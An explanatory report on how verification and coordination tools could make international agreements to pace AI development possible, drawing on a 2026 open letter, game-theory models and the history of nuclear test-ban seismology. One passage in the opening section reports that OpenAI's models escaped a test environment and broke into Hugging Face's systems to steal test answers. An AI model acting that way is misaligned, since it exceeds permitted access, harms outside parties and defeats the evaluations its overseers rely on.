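# Advancing Verification and Coordination Technology to Make AI Agreements Possible

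## What is the case for advancing verification and coordination technology ahead of AI capabilities?

On 28 July 2026, employees of several competing AI companies published a short statement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" the world would need to deliberately slow the automation of AI research, if necessary. The signatories' employers build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories saw a real risk that capabilities would then outgrow anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that each company and country is under heavy competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

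The list had 1,134 names on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the smaller laboratory Thinking Machines. In a saved copy of the first day's list, the GitHub user akrolsmir counted 533 people from Anthropic, nearly half the total, as well as 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

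OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces their replies and a count showing that about a tenth of Anthropic's staff and 3 per cent of OpenAI's signed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters the company had helped to shape the wording. A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test.

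The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause", only the ability to have one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the wording understated a danger to human survival. Mowshowitz thought the restraint was deliberate and wise because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad things were.

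In September Amodei, who had signed the July statement, asked for the slowdown itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Amodei warned that compliance with the third step would be difficult to verify, and the tools that the July statement requested would matter most there.

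### Why rivals may race when both would rather not

Efforts to check on AI development tend to start with compute, meaning the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI systems, and the processing those chips do. Training creates or changes a model, while inference runs a finished one, as when a chatbot answers a question. Both happen in data centres, and an outside observer cannot readily tell which is under way, let alone whether an agreement forbids the model being trained.

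Verification is any process by which one party to an agreement checks whether another is complying. The party checking is the verifier, and the party showing that it complies is the prover. States are usually both at once.

Verification and coordination technology is needed because of the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory. Axios also uses the term to describe the AI companies' position. Suppose that two states can each either restrain their AI development or race. The numbers below are illustrative, with State A's payoff first in each cell; higher is better.

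| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint (3 each) to a mutual race (1 each). But A does better by racing whether B restrains (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). B faces the same choice, so both race and end up with 1 each. This happens even if neither state is malicious or mistaken. A promise to restrain does not help, because each state would gain by secretly breaking it.

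Now suppose that each state can detect a breach with probability *p*, early enough to start racing too. A state that cheats gets 1 if it is caught and 4 if it isn't, for an average of 4 − 3*p*. Keeping the agreement yields 3, so cheating is the better choice only if *p* is below one third, and verification doesn't have to be very reliable to deter it. But verification has to be better when a state could gain more by evading it. If the gain from undetected cheating rises from 4 to 13, as it might for a technology that could give its owner a lasting military advantage, the threshold rises to five sixths.

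Detection also doesn't rule out the outcome in which both states race. A state that expects its rival to race should still race, since restraint would earn it only *p*, which is at most 1. Verification can make restraint stable once both sides expect it, but somebody still has to create that expectation. The calculation also assumes that both states prefer mutual restraint to a race.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

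Building such tools early would be a case of differential technological development, which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks* as an effort to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up helpful ones, above all those that make other technologies less hazardous. He argued that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. But people can affect how fast different technologies develop, and so perhaps which comes first. One example would be developing vaccines before biological weapons.

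Verification fits this scheme a little oddly because, unlike a vaccine, a means of inspecting data centres protects people only if governments also agree on limits. It is valuable because it eases the problem Bostrom started from, that bans are hard to enforce. Bostrom himself listed information technology and surveillance among the things worth pursuing because they make regulation easier to enforce.

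The proposal includes four kinds of tools. Privacy-preserving verification lets a prover run an agreed check on its own secret data and share only the result, in a form the verifier can trust. Chip mechanisms are functions in or near an AI chip that report on how its owner uses it, or limit that use. In AI-assisted negotiation and inspection, AI systems would search for terms both sides could accept, or read one side's sensitive records, answer a single question about compliance and then lose all memory of the rest. Commitment devices stop a party from breaking its promise, slow it down or leave it worse off if it does, so the other side need not rely on catching a breach afterwards.

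Some of these tools are themselves AI, so the question of what to develop first also applies within AI. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues for restricting AI that can automate AI research while speeding up AI that helps with forecasting, policy analysis or the search for treaties. It also points out that, unusually, a state may want its adversary to share access to AI that finds mutually beneficial bargains.

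### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the case for an early push runs as follows.

1. Some agreements to limit AI would leave all parties better off than a race.
2. Uncertainty about compliance blocks those agreements.
3. Technology can reduce that uncertainty at a cost the parties would accept.
4. The technology will not arrive in time without deliberate effort.
5. Political openings may be short, so the tools have to exist before an opening comes.

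An argument like this becomes less likely to hold with each premise it needs. If every premise had a probability of 0.8, given the ones before it, the probability that all five were true would be about one third. The research may still be worth doing, because it costs little compared with the harms at issue. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, applied a similar test in an August 2026 response to the statement, looking for policies that would cost little or bring clear benefits even if the risks proved small.

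Whether an agreement would benefit everyone depends on what the parties would give up. A complete halt would forgo economic growth and new medicines. IFP objected that "pacing" was vague and proposed a narrower meaning, under which governments would specify which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A developer that crossed a threshold would have reason to move chips and staff from that research to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. AI could still improve much faster than it did in 2026.

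Each side gives up less under a limit of that kind than under a halt, so more pairs of rivals should prefer it to a race, but it is far harder to check. An outsider might notice that an idle data centre is drawing little power, but one that has switched from forbidden research to serving customers may look much as it did before. The more attractive agreement therefore depends more on verification. IFP feared that without better tools "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing, since only crude limits could be checked.

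People disagreed that summer about how large the danger was. IFP noted that Anthropic's measurements showed a recent speed-up in AI capabilities, but independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI did not. A month later, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Governments that interpret such evidence differently will also disagree about whether restraint is worthwhile.

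The case depends most on the premise that uncertainty is what blocks agreement. This premise also has the least direct support from AI, where no state has yet negotiated a limit of this kind, so its advocates use evidence from other fields. IFP takes nuclear arms control to suggest that parties often need to be able to verify an agreement before they will enter it. This claim can be checked by examining whether verification was the binding constraint on each past agreement, meaning the obstacle whose removal would by itself have made the agreement possible, or one of several difficulties that governments overcame once they wanted to.

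Access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets that an adversary could exploit. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that computing offers a way around this problem that older inspections lacked. A human inspector remembers everything in view, but both sides can read inspection code line by line to confirm that it retains and transmits only what the job requires. Harack thinks that confidential computing, a feature of existing chips that hides data from the machine's operator, is probably good enough to begin with for commercial models, but would not bet on it withstanding a determined attempt by the United States or China to break it. Companies can therefore probably prove compliance to regulators today without exposing their secrets, but rival great powers cannot yet count on doing the same with each other.

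The market may produce only some of the missing verification technology. Chip makers built confidential computing for commercial customers, and Harack expects further demand from companies that want to prove the quality of their products. But a device able to withstand tampering by a hostile government has few buyers in peacetime. IFP judged that none of the main verification technologies was mature, that most of the promising ones had no working prototype, and that even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide were working on them. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic, meanwhile, were predicting full automation of AI research by 2028. Harack estimates that a robust verification system would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking, so the timing would be tight even if serious work had begun that spring.

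Political openings can form quickly, as the summer of 2026 showed. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and a week later more than a thousand of the industry's employees had signed a public request that few people would have expected a year before. IFP warned that leaders who face public alarm without a prepared plan may seize on blunt measures, such as a proposed ban on AI data centres. Dean Ball, a signatory from OpenAI, did not claim to know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but called it negligent to have no plan for one.

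### Rival views

Many sceptics would reject the premise about uncertainty. They would argue that a lack of political will keeps governments from limiting AI, and that better instruments will not change their minds. A good deal of evidence supports this view. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White, 14 September 2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused American organisations of fearmongering and said that China had no plans to slow down. The United States also has a financial incentive not to limit AI, since Axios attributed roughly 40 per cent of the stock market's value to expectations about AI.

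The US government's own steps have been domestic and voluntary. Six companies that signed a White House accord in September agreed in December to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

In the payoff table, a state that expects to win the race may prefer racing to mutual restraint, and then no value of *p* will persuade it to agree to a deal. For both camps, the difficulty is that unwillingness and mistrust look the same from outside. A government that could not check a rival's compliance has good reason to say it is uninterested in a deal. Public refusals, including those surrounding talks between the United States and China, therefore do not show which obstacle is the real one, though they do weaken the hope that tools alone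 would be enough.

Another objection is that verification is needed but doesn't require new inventions. IFP concedes that within one country, the threat of legal action may already be enough. Forethought similarly argues that for very large training runs, which only a handful of organisations can afford, auditors could visit throughout, supervisors could work inside the company, and whistleblowers would add to the risk of exposure. Anthropic has committed to similar embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to follow. Between states, spies and satellites can look for undeclared data centres, and IFP expects intelligence agencies to do much of the verification if governments reach a deal before the new tools are ready.

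This objection is strong for companies subject to the same law and for blunt international limits, such as a cap on the number of large data centres, but weaker for limits on what a known data centre does. IFP thinks that a reliable international agreement made with present methods would probably need large-scale inspections or outright shutdowns. A state that guards its models as military secrets may refuse inspections and find shutdowns too costly. New technology would be useful in such cases.

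Others fear that the tools would do harm. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds it striking that Bostrom counted surveillance as protective, and expects it to increase risk by default. Nielsen also cites missile shields, which many analysts argued would make a nuclear first strike more tempting for the side that owned them, even though they look purely defensive. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth hastening even included superintelligence, because it would help with other dangers, and Nielsen doubts that many people would still class it that way.

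Chip mechanisms raise the same suspicion. A government could use chips that report their work to treaty inspectors to inform its secret police, or use a mechanism for enforcing an agreement to switch off a customer's chips in a trade dispute. IFP shares some of this concern and does not want a regulatory apparatus that a small set of companies could use to concentrate power. Verification tools could also fail. A state that trusts a faulty monitor will restrain itself while its rival races, which is the worst outcome for that state in the payoff table.

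## When does monitoring make an arms agreement possible?

The payoff calculation above did not count any harm to the state being monitored, although monitoring can expose its secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) presents a formal model of this problem.

Rivals could in principle negotiate the same outcome that an arms race would produce and save the money, but they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. A state could prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect whatever it liked, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse such access because it would make them easier to attack or outcompete. They call this problem the transparency-security trade-off.

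### Closed deals and open deals

The model has two states in dispute over how to divide something, such as territory or influence. One of them, the arming state, can build new weapons. The other, the monitor, wants to stop it. (In an agreement, the arming state is the prover and the monitor is the verifier.)

In each period the monitor either offers a division or starts a damaging conflict, which can mean sanctions or counter-arming as well as war. If the monitor makes an offer, the arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. Rejecting the offer also leads to conflict. After accepting, the arming state can still try to arm in secret. If the attempt succeeds, everyone learns of it at once, and the arming state can demand a better division from then on. If it fails, the monitor may or may not notice.

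Without a deal, the arming state stays closed and keeps trying to arm, and the monitor either tolerates this or starts a conflict. Both outcomes waste resources. Under a deal, the arming state refrains from arming, and the monitor rewards it with a more generous division for as long as the monitor detects no cheating.

In a closed deal, the monitor relies on spies and on national technical means, such as satellites and signals intelligence, which need no cooperation from the monitored state. In an open deal, the monitored state also admits inspectors, permits overflights or hands over records. This makes cheating easier to detect, but inspectors may also recruit informers or identify targets, which might help the monitor in a later conflict.

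### The two requirements

Single letters replace some of Coe and Vaynman's longer symbols here. The thing in dispute is worth 1 per period, or 1/(1 − δ) = 20 over all future periods.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Discount factor: the worth today of a payoff of 1 next period | 0.95 |
| *k* | Cost of trying to arm for one period | 0.2 |
| λ | Chance that the attempt succeeds in that period | 0.1 or 0.2 |
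| τ | Chance that the monitor detects an attempt that fails | unknown |
| *P* | Arming state's value if the deal collapses into conflict | 6 |
| *Q* | Monitor's value if the deal collapses into conflict | 12 |
| *S* | Surplus from a deal: 20 − *P* − *Q* | 2 |
| *N* | Arming state's value once it has armed | 14 |
| *M* | Monitor's value from a conflict that it starts while the arming state is open | unknown |

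The transparency requirement ensures that the arming state would not gain by cheating in secret:

δ(λ + τ(1 − λ))*S* ≥ δλ(*N* − *P*) − *k*

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the gain from arming, *N* − *P*, times the chance of success, discounted by one period, minus the cost. The left side is the expected punishment. The surplus *S* is the most the monitor can offer as a reward for compliance, and the arming state loses it if the attempt succeeds and becomes public, or if the attempt fails and the monitor detects it. A closed deal has to meet only this requirement, with τ set by what the monitor can see on its own.

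An open deal must also meet the security requirement:

1 + δ*M* − *k* + δ(λ*N* + (1 − λ)*P*) ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Either state can leave an open deal. The monitor can use what it has learned to start a conflict next period, which is worth δ*M*. The arming state can shut the inspectors out and start arming, which is worth the remaining terms after the 1. (The 1 is the value of the current period, which the states have already divided.) If leaving is worth more to the two states combined than the total available, no division will keep both in the deal.

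### A worked example

In the slower case, arming succeeds with probability 0.1 per period, so the temptation to cheat is 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 − 0.2, or 0.56. The expected punishment is 1.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ). This must be at least as large as the temptation, so τ must be at least 0.22. The left side of the security requirement is 7.26 + 0.95*M*, which is at most 20 if *M* is no more than about 13.4.

| | Detection needed (τ) | Highest safe conflict value for the monitor (*M*) |
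|---|---|---|
| Slow arming (λ = 0.1) | 0.22 | 13.4 |
| Fast arming (λ = 0.2) | 0.62 | 12.6 |

Doubling the speed of arming nearly triples the detection needed. It also cuts the amount by which openness may improve the monitor's position, from 1.4 to 0.6.

For simplicity, the example holds the punishment values *P* and *Q* fixed. In the full model, a monitor that has learned useful secrets can also fight on better terms when it punishes cheating, which changes both values. If openness moved one unit of conflict value from the arming state to the monitor, the detection needed in the slow case would rise from 0.22 to 0.27.

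In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm and monitor each other, which is closer to the position of the United States and China. Both states then have to be rewarded from the same surplus. If each had the arming cost, speed and gain of the slow case, each would have to detect the other's attempts to arm with probability 0.54. In the fast case, even certain detection would not be enough.

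The one-sided example also shows when a new tool would help. Suppose satellites and spies would detect 30 per cent of failed attempts. That is enough for a closed deal in the slow case, but in the fast case the arming state has to open up until detection reaches 62 per cent. If inspections add 0.25 to *M* for every ten percentage points of extra detection, *M* rises to 12.8 and the deal fails. If a more discreet method adds only 0.15, *M* rises to about 12.5 and the deal is possible, even though neither state is more trusting or more eager to agree.

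A monitoring tool helps if it improves detection without revealing more of the arming state's secrets, or reveals fewer secrets for the same detection. A sharper sensor that also picks up more secrets may not help. A better satellite helps in a different way, by letting the monitor detect more under a closed deal, where the arming state reveals nothing extra.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in Iraq's dealings with weapons inspectors, in the arms talks between the world wars and in the Cold War, which together involved almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. The trade-off is therefore important, but this figure does not show how many of those arms races more discreet inspection would have prevented.

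### If monitoring revealed nothing else

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals only whether a state is complying. This holds however tempting it is to cheat, and detection never has to be perfect. The reason is that a monitoring state with perfect information would see any arming as soon as it began and could respond just as it would have without a deal. Signing would therefore leave it no worse off militarily, and both sides would save the expense of arming and conflict.

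This result is encouraging for privacy-preserving verification, since a check that gave a reliable yes or no and leaked nothing else would remove the trade-off. But the result depends on several assumptions, some of which fit AI badly.

The monitor must be able to respond within the breakout time, which is the time a state needs to gain a decisive benefit after it starts to violate an agreement. In the proof, Coe and Vaynman take λ to be very small, which means that little arming can happen before the monitor reacts. In the example, once λ rises above about 0.28, no deal is possible even if detection is certain and monitoring reveals nothing else, because the arming state succeeds too often before the monitor can act.

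For AI, that margin could shrink while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause frontier development but keep installing chips. At the start, the country that is six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Two years later, with far more compute available for a secret effort, it would need fewer than six. The agreement is sustainable only while the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond, a condition that holds for about 19 months in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The inputs describe an illustrative scenario, not real capabilities, so the dates matter less than the mechanism. The model also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, and leaves out any harm from exposing secrets.

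The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman expect a modest rate of them to make little difference, but a higher rate undermines a deal because a state may be punished even if it complies. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent a week, a fully compliant state would have about a 40 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year. Its rival could investigate before retaliating, but an investigation usually requires more access, which brings back the trade-off.

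In the model, both states also know each other's payoffs. In reality, a government that overestimates its rival's temptation to cheat will demand more access than it needs, and one that underestimates its rival's fear of exposure may take caution as evidence of cheating. Coe and Vaynman think American officials made the second mistake with Iraq, where Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections largely to protect his regime. Governments that disagree about how much an AI lead is worth could easily make either mistake.

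Coe and Vaynman also assume that arming only wastes resources, so a deal to stop it always leaves something to share. But restraint on AI would forgo the benefits of the research, which could be worth more than the resources saved. Their model leaves out this kind of loss, though they acknowledge a version of the problem in a footnote about aircraft and land forces between the wars. Governments could have made limits easier to check by banning all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, but the economic loss might have outweighed the benefit.

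On the other hand, the surplus could be larger than in the example if racing endangered both sides. If a deal saved 4 instead of 2, and the arming state's payoffs stayed the same, the detection needed in the fast case would drop from 0.62 to 0.18. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the trade-off to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. It argues that controlling only the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, has a better chance and could succeed even if the trade-off were not ideal.

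### Which technologies are hardest to monitor

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Almost every military technology also has civilian uses, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines when this prevents an agreement.

They use two measures, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. When distinguishability is low, a monitor needs more access to detect a violation. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. High integration makes access more dangerous for the inspected country. An inspector checking a civilian drone factory for armed models, for example, may learn about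 the country's other drones and its capacity to build more in wartime.

| | Niche technology | Highly integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles. Example: long-range missiles from about 1970 | Inspections are risky, but states can often do without them. Example: warships |
| **Hard to distinguish** | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. Example: production of nuclear material | The "dead zone": states need intrusive inspections and cannot tolerate them. Example: cyber weapons |

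Nuclear technology shows why integration matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to check which it is doing. But nuclear plants usually stand apart from other military activity, so inspectors there learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

Vaynman and Volpe graded 24 technologies, regrading some as they changed over time, for a total of 29 cases. Five cases fell in the dead zone, and only one of those produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has had serious verification problems. These results support the theory, though Vaynman and Volpe graded the technologies themselves, and only two cases fell in the most favourable category. They do not claim that technology alone decides whether states agree.

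Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. A military AI system may look just like a civilian one unless an inspector can examine its inner workings, and that inspection could reveal much about other weapons and products. They therefore suggest that states limit how they use such technologies instead of what they possess. They acknowledge that a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. This would be a serious weakness if building the AI system were itself dangerous.

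Their forecast concerns military applications of AI, but an agreement could limit something easier to see. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a ban on producing nuclear material is easier to monitor than a ban on turning existing material into bombs, which a state could do quickly at any of its military bases. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places the large data centres that train frontier models somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. These data centres are hard to hide because they depend on thousands of advanced chips, a lot of power and a concentrated supply chain. But the same chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and military programmes, so the trade-off is mild for a cap on the number of sites and more severe for limits on what those sites run.

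### Why better monitoring can mean better spying

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) argues that only some tools for better sensing and faster analysis make arms agreements easier.

Small satellites are the most promising monitoring tool because they operate from outside a country's borders. They can photograph a base whether or not the country has signed an agreement, so using the photographs for verification reveals nothing more about the base.

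A tool that works inside the inspected state needs what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, which means that the state can limit what the tool collects and confirm that the limit holds. The state can decide which way a fixed camera points and how sharp its pictures are. It can also set a human inspector's route and the length of the visit, but it can't control what the inspector notices. To prove that an advanced sensor collects only what the states agreed, the monitoring state may have to reveal how the sensor works.

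New technology can also help a state hide things. If it hides secrets unrelated to the agreement, the state can admit inspectors more safely, but the monitor will demand more access if it hides violations. Vaynman expects most methods of concealment to hide both.

AI scores worst of the four technologies in the article, which also covers drones and 3D printing. It can search satellite images and intercepted signals much faster than people can, which improves monitoring from outside. But an inspected state can no longer be sure which details are safe to reveal, because its rival might use AI to combine them with other information and learn something important. The rival is unlikely to explain what its systems can do, and even their developers may be unable to explain how a neural network reached its answer. AI can also produce fake images that conceal a violation or waste the monitor's time.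 Vaynman concludes that AI will make agreements less likely overall, and that cameras and human eyes may remain the main tools of arms control because states understand how much those can reveal.

The article dates from 2021, and its warnings about image-recognition systems that fail in strange ways may apply less now. The concern about inference has probably become more serious as AI has improved. This concern also limits Harack's hope that both sides could read inspection software line by line. They could read a short program that compares two numbers this way, but not a large neural network. Vaynman suggests that rivals build more complex tools together from the start, so that each side knows what the tools can and cannot do.

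### Daley's feedback loop

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that attempts to solve one of these problems can make the others worse. He considers an agreement in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold and let the other monitor it. He assumes both countries want this much warning of each other's progress.

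The inspected state worries about what its rival could infer from the monitoring data. Even a series of summary reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable the country's computing is. The inspected state therefore provides less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state then point to the remaining doubt and demand stronger proof. That proof requires more access, which worries the inspected state even more.

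Daley thinks that better AI strengthens this loop. It can recover some of the lost certainty from limited data, but the inspected state must then worry about what future systems might extract from the same records. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the domestic critics raise the level of detection that a deal needs, while better analysis makes whatever the monitor sees more valuable to it. Both changes make an agreement harder to reach.

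Daley does not measure how strong the loop is, and governments can sometimes reverse it. In the 1980s American negotiators first demanded inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then settled for much less after considering what Soviet inspectors would see in the United States.

To slow the loop, Daley proposes a design requirement that he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, instead of relying only on inspectors' promises to ignore the rest. The inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Technical experts would specify in advance what each tool could reveal, then test how much information leaked when someone asked many questions or combined the answers with other data.

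Nobody has yet shown that this would work for frontier AI against a determined state. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, which is far from a complete inspection system. A filter also doesn't limit what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere, so a state could still worry about what its rival would infer by combining that intelligence with the filter's output.

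Filterability addresses the fear of exposure but does not settle how much doubt a government should accept. To settle that, Daley recommends that the two sides agree in advance on which methods of cheating to test, then have independent teams repeat the tests and publish how uncertain the results are. Opponents could still raise new doubts, but they would have to show that their scenario was realistic before demanding more access.

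## Did better seismology bring about the nuclear test bans?

The closest precedent for funding verification research ahead of an agreement is the American effort to detect underground nuclear tests. It began in 1959, while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were negotiating a ban on all nuclear explosions. Three main treaties followed. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited the size of underground tests, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban them altogether but has not entered into force. Seismology improved greatly over the same period, but it is less clear how much this influenced the treaties.

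### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

If a nuclear test is deep enough underground to trap its radioactive debris, a distant observer has to rely on the shaking of the ground to detect it. Earthquakes also shake the ground and are far more common. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, count about ten earthquakes a day with waves as strong as those from Rainier, the first fully contained underground test, which the United States carried out in Nevada in 1957. Rainier had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tonnes of TNT), compared with about 13 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb.

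A monitor has to detect an event and then identify what caused it. In 1958, experts accepted only one method of identification, which was to check whether the ground first moved up or down. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the ground should first move upwards at every distant station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so the ground should first move downwards at some stations. In practice, background noise often hid the first movement.

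A state could also try to muffle a test. In 1959 Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, because the pressure on the cavity walls would be low enough for the rock to spring back instead of deforming permanently. A US government panel thought a tenfold reduction in the explosion's apparent size was more likely. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, later put the factor at about 70 for low-frequency waves and 7 to 10 for high-frequency ones.

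This method, called cavity decoupling, was physically sound but hard to carry out. In 1962 American researchers planned a cavity for a 100-ton test explosion at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun to build it.

### The Geneva experts and the first reversal

Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in July 1958 to work out how to monitor a ban. Their only seismic record of a contained underground nuclear explosion came from the Rainier test. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts, while two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events down to 1 kiloton would take about 650 stations. The conference recommended a system based on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, which was supposed to identify 90 per cent of events down to 5 kilotons. That would leave 20 to 100 suspicious events a year, depending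 on the estimate. Inspectors would have to visit the sites, but the two blocs could not agree on who would decide when to send them.

Formal negotiations began on 31 October, and the three powers soon stopped testing. By January the Americans had lost confidence in the plan. New tests in Nevada suggested that the network would be reliable only down to about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, it was clear by the early 1970s that the true number was about zero.

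Technical doubt was thus a real obstacle in 1959, though much of it turned out to be mistaken. But it did not rule out every agreement on underground tests. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted this threshold a month later and agreed to joint research to lower it. The two sides still disagreed about inspections and about a Soviet demand to suspend smaller tests too. In May a summit in Paris collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

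The testing moratorium, which had no verification system, lasted until the Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) attributes the trouble in the talks to uncertainty about verification, but also to domestic pressure to resume testing and to each side's desire to win over public opinion.

### What Project Vela found

The US Department of Defense started Project Vela in September 1959, on the advice of a panel chaired by the physicist Lloyd Berkner. According to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), the project aimed to detect smaller explosions, identify them reliably and develop techniques for on-site inspection. The military also wanted to learn about Soviet weapons tests, so it had a reason to fund the research whether or not a treaty followed.

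Before 1960, pure seismology in the United States received about $0.7 million a year in national funding. Bates (1961), in *Vela Uniform*, reports that Project Vela's branch on underground explosions grew from $10 million in its first fiscal year to a rate of about $66 million in the next. That made it the country's largest Earth science programme. Spending on seismology reached $202 million by 1970, without adjusting for inflation. Another branch of the project developed satellites to detect nuclear explosions.

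Some results came quickly. Vela paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismic stations. Researchers found that putting instruments in deep boreholes made signals five to ten times clearer against the background noise. They also found that the Soviet Union had only about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75. The earlier estimate of 100 had relied on records from 1932 and 1936.

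Other results were discouraging. When the United States exploded a 3-kiloton device in New Mexico in 1961, the depth estimated from seismic data was about 130 kilometres, far too deep for a bomb. The real depth was about 350 metres. The inspection rules that the Soviet Union had proposed would have classified the explosion as an earthquake.

The most important discovery came too late for the negotiations. In 1963 seismologists compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions and found that most of the earthquakes produced much larger surface waves, which travel along the ground. Comparing these with the waves that travel through the Earth's interior distinguished explosions from earthquakes far better than the direction of the first movement did. By the late 1960s, Richards and Zavales conclude, seismologists could achieve what the United States had wanted in 1963. At magnitude 4.5 and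 above, they could rule out 90 per cent of events as too deep or too far out at sea, and identify the rest from their surface waves. The network would still have needed more stations in Eurasia.

### Three inspections or seven

Meanwhile, the negotiators had been arguing about how many suspicious events inspectors could visit each year in the Soviet Union.

| Date | US demand | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
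| 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

Vela research partly explains why the United States reduced the number of inspections it required. In November 1962 Arthur Dean, the chief US negotiator, told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that because of this research the United States could accept fewer than twelve. Kuznetsov later said that Dean had offered three. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean (1963) denied this and recalled saying the number would have to be nearer eight or ten.

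But the American demand for inspections fell more slowly than the number of unidentified events. Dean had earlier used a ratio of one inspection for every five unidentified events. By August 1962 Vela's data suggested that the Soviet Union would have only 10 to 15 such events a year above magnitude 4.75. At the old ratio, that would have meant two or three inspections, which was what the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering. The latest American draft also covered smaller explosions, which would have increased the number of suspicious events. Even so, Daley argues that both the Soviet offer of three and the American demand for seven were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept.

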